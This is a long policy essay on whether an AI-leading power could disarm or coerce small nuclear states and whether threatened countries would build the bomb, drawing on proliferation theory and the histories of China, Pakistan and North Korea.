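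The tenfold saving is an extrapolation. Direct production costs were 31 to 51 percent of spending at the two companies, so if AI made all their research and office work free, prices would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale has reasons to think they could fall a good deal. Production includes engineering and quality control, and some components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products also require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances. These are good reasons to expect large savings, but they do not establish that the savings would be tenfold.

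A longer essay by Pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, starts from an American interceptor that cost about $70 million in 2011. He guesses that AI could reduce this to about $3 million. But each interceptor's silo costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, which AI would do little to make cheaper. With the silo included, the total falls from $91 million to $24 million, a less than fourfold reduction. Pimpale suggests that several interceptors could share a site. He calls the fall in cost the central uncertainty in his case for missile defence, and he doubts that AI can easily supply the practical know-how needed for mass production.

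For a very small arsenal, the cost ratio may matter less than the total cost. Ten extra missiles at $1 million each would cost the leader $100 million to counter even at the old ratio of ten to one, and the United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. A newcomer's missiles would be cheap to counter if the interceptors worked reliably. A reversed ratio matters more to a state that tries to make itself safer by building a larger arsenal. Pimpale expects such a build-up to help at first, because the leader must expand its own forces in response. Past arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive, but in this one every round would hurt the weaker side more.

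The same trend would weaken the arsenal as a bargaining chip. Pimpale argues that the leader would negotiate based on its expected future strength, so a deal could look shockingly harsh given the current gap in power and still be better than any deal available a few years later.

### Pressure that stays below the nuclear threshold

An AI leader might be able to control a small country without attacking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly", and dominance below the nuclear level might be enough.

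*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives Taiwan as an example. To secure the island's independence, the United States could slowly build an overwhelming conventional advantage while using propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war would end in humiliating defeat. It could also sabotage Chinese industry and military research through many small, plausibly deniable attacks. Each would be too minor to justify a nuclear reply, but together they would widen the American advantage.

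Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, examines this kind of attack in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He writes about sabotage of a rival's AI programme, but the reasoning applies to other targets. He is certain that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response, though neither side may know in advance where that threshold lies. Threats of retaliation also do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. But an operation small enough to hide will often do limited damage, so a leader that wanted quick results might have to expose itself.

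Persuasion could work on the people who would order a launch. The essay predicts that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion would be very effective against a leader who faces it alone, but much less effective against one with a trusted AI adviser to check its arguments. A government that rented its AI from the leading power would find it harder to get such an adviser.

Economic decline might bring down a nuclear state without a war. The author points out that the United States never defeated the Soviet Union in war, yet the expense of the arms race contributed to its collapse. The precedent supports only part of the argument. The Soviet state collapsed despite its huge arsenal, but no foreign army invaded when it broke up, and Russia kept the weapons. North Korea's government has also survived decades of poverty. Obsolescence can deprive a nuclear state of its influence and perhaps its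 political system, but it has not yet led to foreign rule over one.

The leader would also have to judge each demand correctly. The author admits that a ruler might put up with a great deal and then react violently to a slight that touched on personal honour or domestic politics. The $100 billion concession in the earlier example stops being profitable once the risk of retaliation exceeds one in 400. No government can measure risks that small, and one that misjudged them could lose several cities.

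### Untested weapons and slow construction

Pimpale and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* both deal mainly with existing arsenals. Pimpale treats the United States and China as the only plausible attackers and Russia as a further target. He largely leaves out the smaller nuclear states for lack of space, but remarks that much the same tactics would work against them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives those states one paragraph. Neither examines a country that builds its first weapons because it fears an AI leader. It is reasonable to infer that such a country would be the easiest target of all, but alliances could complicate this. Pimpale notes that an attacker may have to disarm a victim's nuclear-armed allies at the same time.

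A leader would also have to risk its cities on equipment that it had never used in a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is less confident on this point than its conclusion suggests. It argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk, and it gives low odds of success without missile defences. Goldstein and Salib call it "far from obvious" that AI could disarm a nuclear rival. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would still have to decide whether to believe it. The leader would have fewer warheads to find in an arsenal of ten than in China's arsenal of hundreds, but it would still need to be sure that there were only ten.

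Defences also take time to build. The Trump administration has estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, will take three years, which the essay calls generous. Pimpale allows three to five years for a shield that could stop the weapons that survived a first strike, and he thinks such a large project would be very hard to hide. An existing nuclear power could use those years to add warheads or sabotage the shield. A country without the bomb would have to spend them building its first weapons, and might finish just as the shield began to work.

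### When belief is enough

Mueller argues that stability depends less on whether AI can disarm a nuclear state than on whether leaders believe that it can or soon will. The editors of the volume by Kreps and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". *Demonstrating Restraint* also suggests that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid losing their sovereignty.

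Pimpale expects the effects to begin before anyone finishes a shield or satellite network. Nuclear states that doubt their deterrents would enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack, and target the leader's AI and chip industries. Weaker states that are losing ground might also find it attractive to automate launch decisions, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

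These arguments concern existing nuclear powers, and it is less clear how the same belief would affect a country without the bomb. If its government were convinced that no small arsenal could survive, it would have little reason to pay for one. But if it thought a bomb would work for another ten years, it might hurry to build one, hoping to use those years to develop its own AI or negotiate from a stronger position. The pessimistic view could therefore encourage proliferation among governments that only partly accept it. It could also give an AI leader that doubted its own future defences a reason to attack such a programme early.

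The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the danger that governments may misjudge how far a rival's AI has advanced, which makes mistakes likely on both sides. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. In his earlier chapter, Mueller advised a leading country not to oversell what its AI could do to others. He doubted that Washington could do much to calm such fears, since AI companies attract investment by promising that their technology will change everything.

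## View three: most exposed states would not build the bomb

The third view holds that most countries with reason to fear an AI leader would never build nuclear weapons, so the strength of a small arsenal would rarely matter. For eighty years, most countries able to make nuclear weapons have chosen not to, and countries have less dangerous ways to gain leverage over an AI leader. Nearly all the research behind this view is about ordinary military threats, so applying it to an AI leader requires some inference.

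### The record of restraint

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one, and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. (A second summary of the paper, from its co-publisher, gives 16 programmes.) Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which extends Bleek's list to 2023, counts一programmes that sought only the ability to build a bomb at short notice as pursuit, so some of the seventeen may have wanted no more than that.

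The countries that could have built a bomb are a more useful starting point for judging restraint. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, also count 31, but their figure is for countries that developed the capacity to make nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them, or 32 percent, went on to acquire the weapons. Fuhrmann's later data cover 33 countries, which lowers the share to 30 percent.

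One in three is not especially low, but it probably overstates the chance that a country with a civilian nuclear industry will build a bomb, since the figure includes countries such as the United States that developed the technology because they wanted the bomb. Proliferation has also slowed. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) notes that six of today's nine nuclear states had their weapons before the NPT came into force in 1970. Only Pakistan and North Korea have joined them since the Cold War ended, and Pakistan probably had a weapon by 1990.

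Fuhrmann thinks governments rarely abandon a nuclear weapons programme once they have fully committed to it. Seventeen programmes led to only ten arsenals, but most of the countries that turned back had been keeping their options open all along. Iraq was fully committed from 1981 to 1991, and it took a war and intrusive inspections to stop it. If fear of an AI-leading power did push a government into a fully committed programme, past experience gives little reason to expect it to stop voluntarily.

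### Threats, politics and prestige

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three explanations for these choices. One is the security model, under which states build the bomb when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in any other way. Strong states build their own weapons, and weak ones look for a nuclear-armed ally. An AI lead would increase the threat to almost every state, and if the leader were also the ally, weak states would lose their usual alternative to building the bomb. If security were all that mattered, demand for nuclear weapons should surge.

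This model has long predicted more nuclear states than have appeared. Sagan complains that scholars tend to start from a government's decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. He uses India to show what they miss. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. India neither began a crash programme nor made a consistent effort to get another country's protection. Its scientists and politicians argued for years, and it did not test a device until 1974.

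Sagan thinks domestic politics explains the timing better. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the test on the advice of a small circle of aides and nuclear scientists, and her defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days beforehand. She was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike. In the month after the test, public support for her rose by a third. Sagan admits this does not prove her motive. But if governments can take ten years to respond to a neighbour's bomb, they may respond just as slowly to a rival's AI.

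Domestic politics can also encourage proliferation. In South Africa, the minister of mines authorized the preliminary research that began in 1971, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. In Sagan's second model, scientists, officers and politicians who already want a bomb use foreign threats to justify building one. Another country's lead in AI would give them a new justification, especially in countries with large nuclear industries.

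Argentina is a more encouraging example. It lost the Falklands War in 1982 to a nuclear-armed opponent, which should have strengthened its interest in the bomb. Instead, Argentina and Brazil announced in 1990 that they would abandon their nuclear weapons efforts. New civilian governments had come to power in both countries with the support of banks and exporters that wanted access to world markets. But losing a war over distant islands did not threaten Argentina's existence, and an AI leader might threaten much more.

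Etel Solingen, another political scientist, argues from cases like these that governments dependent on trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because a programme would isolate them, while inward-looking governments have less to lose. Germany, Japan and South Korea all depend heavily on trade, and they could also lose access to the leader's AI if they started a weapons programme. Solingen allows for an exception when an inward-looking neighbour seeks the bomb, but Debs and Monteiro point out that South Korea had such a neighbour and still did not build one.

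The prospect of losing trade deters a government from building a bomb only while it has trade to lose. If the United States produced 99 percent of world output, as Forethought imagines, it might need very little from foreign exporters. The companies that now have the most to lose from sanctions would then be weaker opponents of a bomb, while fear of the United States would be growing.

Sagan's third model concerns norms, or shared beliefs about how a respectable state behaves. Countries may want nuclear weapons for some of the same reasons they want national airlines and Olympic teams. The NPT has helped establish a norm against acquiring them, and Maria Rublee credits that norm with nearly halting proliferation. Debs and Monteiro suspect that much of what she calls persuasion was pressure from the nuclear powers. If they are right, the norm depends partly on how its strongest enforcer behaves.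 If that enforcer used its AI lead to coerce other countries, politicians there could easily portray the norm as a way to keep them defenceless.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans puts more weight on individual leaders. He studied leaders from France, Australia, Argentina and India, and found that the few with definite nuclear ambitions were what he calls oppositional nationalists. Hymans (2023) attributes such leaders' desire for the bomb to fear and pride, and doubts that ordinary cost-benefit calculation explains much of it. Because the consequences of acquiring the bomb are hard to foresee, he thinks scholars should ask why any states have nuclear weapons rather than why so few do.

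On his theory, an AI lead would produce new arsenals only where an oppositional nationalist held office. There would probably be few, but the number would be hard to forecast. Debs and Monteiro object that a leader's view of the world must depend partly on the threats the country faces. Repeated humiliation by the AI-leading power might well help oppositional nationalists win elections.

### Stopping at latency

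A state that wants some protection can also stop short of building a weapon. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) argues that so few countries have built nuclear weapons partly because latency, the ability to build one, offers some of the benefits at a lower cost. A secret Brazilian government document from 1978 described latency as a source of political and economic bargaining power. A former Japanese defence minister thought it had "very great defensive deterrent functions".

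Fuhrmann tested such beliefs by comparing pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. He used their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were before and after one of them gained the ability to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

| Behaviour of the newly latent state | Change in similarity to its rival |
|---|---|
| Showed restraint | Rose by 8 to 12 percent for at least six years |
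| Raced for a bomb | Fell by 10 to 32 percent |

Restrained latent states also experienced fewer international crises. Those that raced for a bomb ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

United Nations votes are a loose measure of influence. More similar voting does not show which rival moved towards the other, and few of an AI leader's demands would come to a vote. Fuhrmann himself relies more on his case studies. He explains that the benefits depend on how other governments perceive a programme, and officials within one government can disagree about that.

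He also argues that, against an invasion that could topple a government quickly, latency helps only a country within days of having a bomb. It would do little against small demands, because the threat to build a bomb is believable only when the stakes are high. It would be most useful against severe but slow pressure.

*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) identifies Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the countries best placed to use latent deterrence. All three can make fissile material, and few foreign observers think any of them is racing to build weapons. But Fuhrmann is considering threats against adversaries such as China. When American allies have moved closer to a bomb, the United States has tended to reassure them by sending more troops, which would do little to help a country that is afraid of the United States.

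### Leverage without weapons

Writers who advise middle powers on AI mostly recommend forms of leverage other than nuclear weapons. In the first stage of Forethought's two-stage plan, countries would try to keep as much economic and military weight as they could while AI advanced. Their main aim would be to get the best AI systems on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

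Access to American AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI companies may capture only a small part of the value their products create, and much of the rest could go to the owners of factories, brands and specialist knowledge, most of which are outside the United States. To secure access, middle powers could threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later they could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off.

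A kill switch is also a form of deterrence by punishment. It would do far less damage than a nuclear strike on cities, but a threat to use it in a dispute over access to AI would be more believable. Its weakness is that the United States would have to agree to it.

In the second stage, middle powers would press for superintelligence that refuses to help the United States or China overpower them. Forethought's optimistic case is that the United States would give up little by agreeing, because it has no great wish to conquer its allies. But a promise that no later government could undo would require giving an AI system lasting military and political power, and other countries would find the promise very hard to verify.

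Forethought's advice to "maintain" a nuclear second strike as leverage in these negotiations applies only to Britain and France. Forethought does not advise the other middle powers to build one.

Chatham House suggests several other options. A country can become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It can pool its resources with neighbours, as European countries did to create the aircraft maker Airbus. Or it can combine foreign and domestic suppliers so that no single supplier has leverage over it, which is roughly what Japan is doing.

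Some of this leverage already exists. Using it breaks no nuclear treaty and gives the leader much less reason for a preventive attack than building a bomb would, so a cautious government would probably try it first. But Forethought warns that the leverage will shrink as the leader pulls ahead. A leader that could make its own advanced chips would no longer need Dutch machines or Taiwanese factories. A government that turned to nuclear weapons only after these options had failed might have very little time left to build them.

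### When the protector is the threat

Much of this restraint depended on American guarantees, so it is weak evidence of what the same allies would do if they came to fear the United States itself.

Debs and Monteiro offer the most useful theory for this case, because they consider a state's allies and enemies together. They argue that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing if the gain in security exceeds the cost of the programme. It has the opportunity if its enemies would be worse off attacking it preventively than letting it finish. A reliable ally makes a state less willing, but any powerful ally can give it more opportunity by making it more dangerous to attack.

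They find that states have acquired nuclear weapons in only two situations. Either a conventionally strong state faced a serious threat, or a threatened state had a powerful ally it could not fully rely on. No weak state without a nuclear-armed protector has ever acquired them. Their theory predates the current worry about AI. It implies the following for an American ally with weaker armed forces than the AI leader's.

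| Situation | Would it want a bomb? | Could it finish one? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States leads, and the ally trusts it | No | Does not arise |
| The United States leads, and the ally fears it | Yes | Probably not, unless another great power protects it |
| China leads, and the American guarantee looks sound | No | Does not arise |
| China leads, and the American guarantee is fading | Yes | Possibly, while American protection still deters an attack |

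If allies feared a United States that led in AI, few might build nuclear arsenals, but only because they could not safely finish them. The usual American methods of restraining allies might work less well. Debs and Monteiro find that a threat to withdraw protection can stop a weak ally such as Taiwan, but that the United States usually has to offer a stronger ally more, such as extra troops or nuclear weapons on its soil. An ally that feared the United States might not mind losing American protection, and would hardly want more American troops.

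The third view is weakest if China leads in AI and the American security guarantee is fading. Japan or South Korea would then have a powerful enemy and an unreliable ally, which is one of the two situations in which states have built nuclear weapons before.

Similar warnings have been wrong before. Sagan explained in 1996 that, under the security model, American guarantees would become less reliable after the Cold War and each new arsenal would encourage the next, but no such wave of proliferation followed. Debs and Monteiro expected proliferation to stay slow as long as the United States kept its overwhelming conventional superiority. An American AI lead would probably extend that superiority, but a Chinese lead could end it.

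Even if most exposed states did not build the bomb, a few exceptions would matter. Fuhrmann counts 23 countries that have had the technology to make nuclear weapons without building any. If one in ten of them built weapons, there would be two or three new nuclear states, about as many as have appeared since the Cold War ended.

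## Did fear of a far stronger rival drive earlier bomb programmes? China, Pakistan and North Korea

China, Pakistan and North Korea were all poor countries that built nuclear weapons while facing a much stronger enemy. They are the best historical evidence that being far weaker than an enemy can make a state want the bomb. But each government also had other reasons, and several states in equally dangerous positions never built one.

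### China and American nuclear threats

Communist China was a year old when it went to war with the United States in Korea. In November 1950 President Harry Truman said publicly that the United States was considering using the atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum in the United States, Washington made similar threats when Mao Zedong offered to support the communists fighting French rule in Indochina. In September 1954 Chinese artillery began shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and that December the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan. Mao authorised a bomb project in January 1955.

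The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, considers the Taiwan crisis central to Mao's decisions about the bomb. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo that China would have the atomic bomb as well as more aircraft and artillery, because it needed the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied".

The best-known American threat came too late to explain Mao's decision to build the bomb. *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58* (Kulacki, 2020) dates President Dwight Eisenhower's public threat of nuclear strikes on China to March 1955, two months after Mao approved the project. The earlier threats may still have influenced him. But Chansoria (2013) points out that Mao's revolutionary generation came to power with beliefs that might have led it to build the bomb even without the crises. This is plausible, since Britain and France also wanted nuclear weapons partly because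 they thought a great power should have them.

Soviet help made the choice easier. Moscow began helping China set up nuclear research laboratories in 1953 and agreed in early 1955 to supply a reactor (Szalontai and Radchenko, *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*). The historians Shen and Xia argue that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered nuclear assistance in 1954 only because he needed Mao's support in a power struggle at home. A second Taiwan crisis in 1958 alarmed him, and in June 1959 he withdrew a promise to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb. By August 1960 he had recalled every Soviet specialist working on the programme. China continued alone, building on what they had left behind, and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

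By then China was on bad terms with both superpowers, and the bomb gave it only limited relief. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet border, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Although China had been a nuclear power for five years, it agreed to resume border talks. The United States continued to protect Taiwan, and in 1996 it sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area after China fired missiles into nearby waters. China's relations with the United States improved in the early 1970s, but mainly because both governments feared the Soviet Union.

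For decades China kept only a small nuclear force, meant solely for retaliation. On the day of its first test it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and in the early 2000s it still had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. The force is now growing, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, most of them stored apart from their launchers. China may have felt safe with a small force because it was too large for any enemy to occupy easily, an advantage a smaller country would not have.

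### Pakistan and the defeat of 1971

Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who wrote a history of the country's programme, calls the 1950s and 1960s its "reluctant phase", according to Carnegie's *Eating Grass* (2012). Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, foreign minister for part of that time, was much keener. When asked after the 1965 war with India what Pakistan would do if India went nuclear, he said Pakistanis would "have to eat grass" and get a bomb or buy one, according to *Bhutto & US nuclear politics* (2016) in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He may already have asked China for help in March 1965, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, which bases this on a hint in testimony he gave years later while on trial.

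In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in two weeks. East Pakistan, which had more than half of the country's people, became independent as Bangladesh. Neither the United States nor China stepped in to prevent it. Bhutto took power on 20 December. A month later, according to Dawn, he summoned Pakistan's leading scientists to a secret meeting in the city of Multan. He told them that Pakistan needed the bomb and put Munir Ahmad Khan, a US-trained engineer, in charge of the work.

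Security was not the only motive. Some of the scientists guessed that Bhutto wanted to raise morale after the loss of East Pakistan. An Indian author's account published in ThePrint emphasises revenge for the humiliation. A bomb programme also gave Bhutto, the new leader of a defeated country, something impressive to promise.

Pakistan officially dates its programme to 1974, after India tested a nuclear device on 18 May, which would make it a response to a nuclear rival. Pakistani accounts of the Multan meeting make an earlier start there more convincing, at a time when India had overwhelming conventional superiority but no bomb. But Bhutto had worried about an Indian bomb since at least 1965, so he probably never separated that fear from his fear of India's conventional strength. India's test certainly added urgency. Dawn recounts that Bhutto told reporters the next day that nuclear blackmail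 would not intimidate Pakistan.

Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, because it wants them to make up for India's larger conventional forces. In 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear planning staff, told two Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of the country, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it from within. The last two conditions cover kinds of pressure that an AI leader might prefer to invasion. But an opponent could reasonably doubt that Pakistan would start a nuclear war over a blockade.

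India has not tried to repeat its victory of 1971. In 1999 it drove Pakistani forces from the mountains around Kargil without sending troops across the line that divides Kashmir. In 2001 and 2002 it mobilised its army for months but did not attack. Since then it has gradually used more force. It bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019, and in May 2025 it struck air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep the 2025 fighting conventional.

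India therefore seems to have learned by experience that it can hit Pakistan harder than it once dared. An AI-leading power could test a new nuclear state's limits in the same way, perhaps with better intelligence about how that state's leaders were reacting.

### North Korea and the loss of Soviet support

North Korea became interested in nuclear technology in the late 1950s, when fear of attack was only one of several motives. Szalontai and Radchenko, using Soviet and Hungarian archives, describe a competition with South Korea, which finished its first research reactor in 1960, before the North started building one. China's programme also showed that a poor communist country could develop a bomb largely by itself. In December 1969 the North Korean foreign minister warned the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that Japan could have an atomic bomb "at any time".

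Radchenko (2015), in *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, thinks North Korea still wanted nuclear technology mainly for electricity well into the 1980s. Its founding leader, Kim Il Sung, had wanted the bomb since at least the early 1960s, but Radchenko does not think he was irreversibly committed to building one.

In September 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, flew to Pyongyang to explain that Moscow would recognise South Korea. Kim Il Sung refused to see him. The North Korean foreign minister, Kim Yeong-nam, handed him a memorandum instead, which the last Soviet ambassador describes in his memoirs (Kapto (1996), in *Excerpts from Recollections by the Former Soviet Ambassador in North Korea*). In it, North Korea warned that recognition would cancel the alliance treaty of 1961, and that it would then have to leave the NPT and develop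 weapons to counter the American nuclear arms in the South. It also accused Moscow of helping South Korea to absorb the North, much as West Germany was about to absorb East Germany.

North Korea linked its nuclear programme to the loss of a protector more directly than most governments have. But its threat was also a bargaining move, and it became more cooperative when the danger seemed to recede. In September 1991 the United States announced that it would remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. In December the two Koreas pledged not to make or possess nuclear weapons, and in January 1992 the North signed an inspection agreement that it had put off for years.

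Radchenko argues that Kim wanted as much as he could get in return for complying, including direct talks with Washington. Moscow offered him nothing, threatened to stop selling him fighter aircraft, and hinted that it might cut off his oil. More reassurance might have slowed the programme, but this is uncertain because inspectors soon found evidence that the North had understated its plutonium production.

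Pyongyang drew public lessons from two later wars. When the United States attacked Iraq in March 2003, the ruling party's newspaper said North Korea would have met "the same miserable fate" if it had accepted inspections and disarmed, as Dawn reported. The following month the government declared that disarmament through inspection "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it". According to Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Week in Review 11 April 2003* (2003), the government had also lost faith in the security guarantees it had recently been demanding.

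One statement from that April called for a force strong enough to repel an attack with ultra-modern weapons. The fear of such an attack is close to the fear that a rival's AI lead might cause. In June 2003 the state news agency also gave an economic reason, saying that a nuclear deterrent would let the country cut its conventional forces and move people and money into the civilian economy (KCNA's *DPRK 'Nuclear Deterrent Force' To Be Built If US Maintains 'Hostile Policy'*).

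Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. In March 2011 American, French and British forces attacked it during an uprising against its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry called this a "serious lesson", according to Deccan Herald. In a longer version of the statement, in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, the ministry accused the United States of coaxing Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026, North Korean state media credited the country's "nuclear shield and sword" with sparing it a similar attack, according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*.

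These statements are propaganda, and they cannot explain why the programme began, because it was already decades old by 2003. But they help explain why Pyongyang has refused to give it up. They also give politicians elsewhere the argument that Iraq and Libya were attacked after giving up their programmes.

Estimates of North Korea's current arsenal vary widely. Kristensen and Korda think it had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough fissile material for at least 90. In August 2026 President Trump put the number at 57. South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, then told parliament that it was typically thought to be between 80 and 120, but later said the figure came from a private research institute, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). The arsenal could soon grow faster. An expert cited in 38 North's *North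 Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) thinks a new enrichment plant could produce enough material for at least four to eight weapons a year.

North Korea has also become more willing to threaten nuclear use. A 2022 law permits a pre-emptive nuclear strike if the government believes an attack is imminent (Garcia, *From Pyongyang to Seoul*, 2025). In June 2026 Kim Jong Un said that acting as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with an unpredictable world (AsiaOne, *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state*, 2026).

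### Conventional weakness or a nuclear rival?

The three governments were not afraid of quite the same thing.

| Country | Did its main enemy have the bomb? | Conventional position | Main allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1955 | Yes | Had fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea | Soviet Union, still helping |
| Pakistan, 1972 | No | Had just lost a war and more than half its people | United States and China, which had stayed out of the war |
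| North Korea, 1990 | Yes | Far weaker than the United States, and falling behind South Korea | Soviet Union, about to recognise South Korea |

China is weak evidence that conventional inferiority leads to proliferation. Its army had held off the Americans in Korea, but it had no way to counter their nuclear weapons. Pakistan is much better evidence, because Bhutto launched the programme after a conventional defeat by India, which had not yet tested a nuclear device. North Korea had reason to fear both conventional and nuclear superiority.

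A country facing an AI leader would probably be most like North Korea. The United States and China, the most likely leaders, already have nuclear weapons, and an AI lead would add a growing conventional advantage. But neither has directly threatened Japan or Germany with nuclear attack the way the United States threatened China in the 1950s. If Japan or Germany built nuclear weapons because of AI, they would be responding mainly to the conventional and economic gap. Among China, Pakistan and North Korea, only Pakistan clearly shows that such a gap can be enough to drive a country to build them.

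All three also had help from a stronger country. The Soviet Union trained Chinese and North Korean scientists, and China later gave Pakistan a great deal of support. This fits Debs and Monteiro's finding that weak states have acquired nuclear weapons only when they had a powerful protector.

### Invasion and coercion

No enemy has tried to conquer China, Pakistan or North Korea since they acquired nuclear weapons. This is limited evidence that the weapons deterred invasion, because the United States also did not invade China before its first nuclear test in 1964, or North Korea between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and the North's first test in 2006. Pakistan offers the clearest comparison, because it lost East Pakistan, with about half its population, in the 1971 war before it had the bomb and has lost nothing comparable since.

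The bomb has done much less to stop coercion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States demanded that Pakistan abandon the Taliban, whom it had supported for years, and help with the war in Afghanistan. Pakistan agreed within days. Its president, Pervez Musharraf, told the country that a wrong decision could endanger its nuclear and missile forces. The arsenal was one more thing Pakistan could lose, and it did not protect the country from American pressure. In 2011 American commandos flew deep into Pakistan without permission and killed Osama bin Laden.

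Pakistan had no missile that could reach the United States, so it could not threaten American cities the way North Korea now might. Most new nuclear states would also lack such a missile for years.

North Korea has gained more attention than relief from pressure. Kim Jong Un met Trump three times in 2018 and 2019, and in August 2026 Trump said they would meet again that year. But the meetings did not end the sanctions that the United Nations has imposed on North Korea since its first nuclear test. Some governments might accept such sanctions in return for guaranteed survival. For Japan or Germany, decades of economic isolation could be worse than many of the demands an AI-leading power would make.

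### States that did not build

Studying only the countries that built the bomb makes fear seem a more reliable cause than it is. Egypt's experience resembles Pakistan's. In 1967 Israel, which was acquiring nuclear weapons at about the same time, destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours and occupied the Sinai. Egypt already had a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, but it did not build a bomb. It rebuilt its army, fought a limited war in 1973, moved closer to the United States, and recovered the Sinai through a peace treaty.

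Other weak countries responded to far stronger rivals without starting bomb programmes. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, then preserved its independence by staying neutral and deferring to Moscow in foreign policy. Cuba relied on Soviet support, and on an American promise not to invade after the missile crisis of 1962. Vietnam fought the United States for years and repelled a Chinese invasion in 1979 without a nuclear programme. Ukraine did not start one after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

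South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on an American security guarantee against North Korea's growing arsenal. In August 2026 its defence minister repeated that the country had no plan to develop nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

Lack of industry only partly explains why some of these countries did not build a bomb. Pakistan had very little nuclear industry when it began its programme in 1972, while South Korea has a large one today and no bomb. The list is too informal to show how often threatened states build bombs, but it does show that inferiority can also lead to a peace settlement, reliance on an ally, or accommodation. Finnish-style accommodation would probably be the easiest of these to begin with an AI leader, but it would be safe only if the leader stayed content with limited deference as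 its advantage grew.

### Fear of something new

China, Pakistan and North Korea had each fought a war against the country they feared most, so their leaders did not have to persuade anyone that that country was dangerous. Japan and Germany have been American allies for most of the past eighty years, and many of their voters would find it hard to see the United States as a military threat, however good its AI became. Japanese leaders would have much less trouble explaining a fear of a Chinese AI lead, because Japan already regards China as a rival.

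The earlier threats were also easy to see. Bhutto could point to a lost war, and Kim Il Sung to an ally that was changing sides. An AI lead might not produce a comparable event. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps expects a long period in which governments cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same volume that this is partly because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, whereas nuclear technology depends on distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe.

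This uncertainty could delay a decision to build. Pakistan talked about a bomb for years and committed to one only after a disaster. If Japan or Germany also waited for proof, the proof might be the AI leader's first successful act of coercion, and by then the takeoff window could be nearly over. But uncertainty can also make governments assume the worst, and a ministry that could not measure a rival's lead might ask for a bomb because it could not rule out that the lead was decisive.

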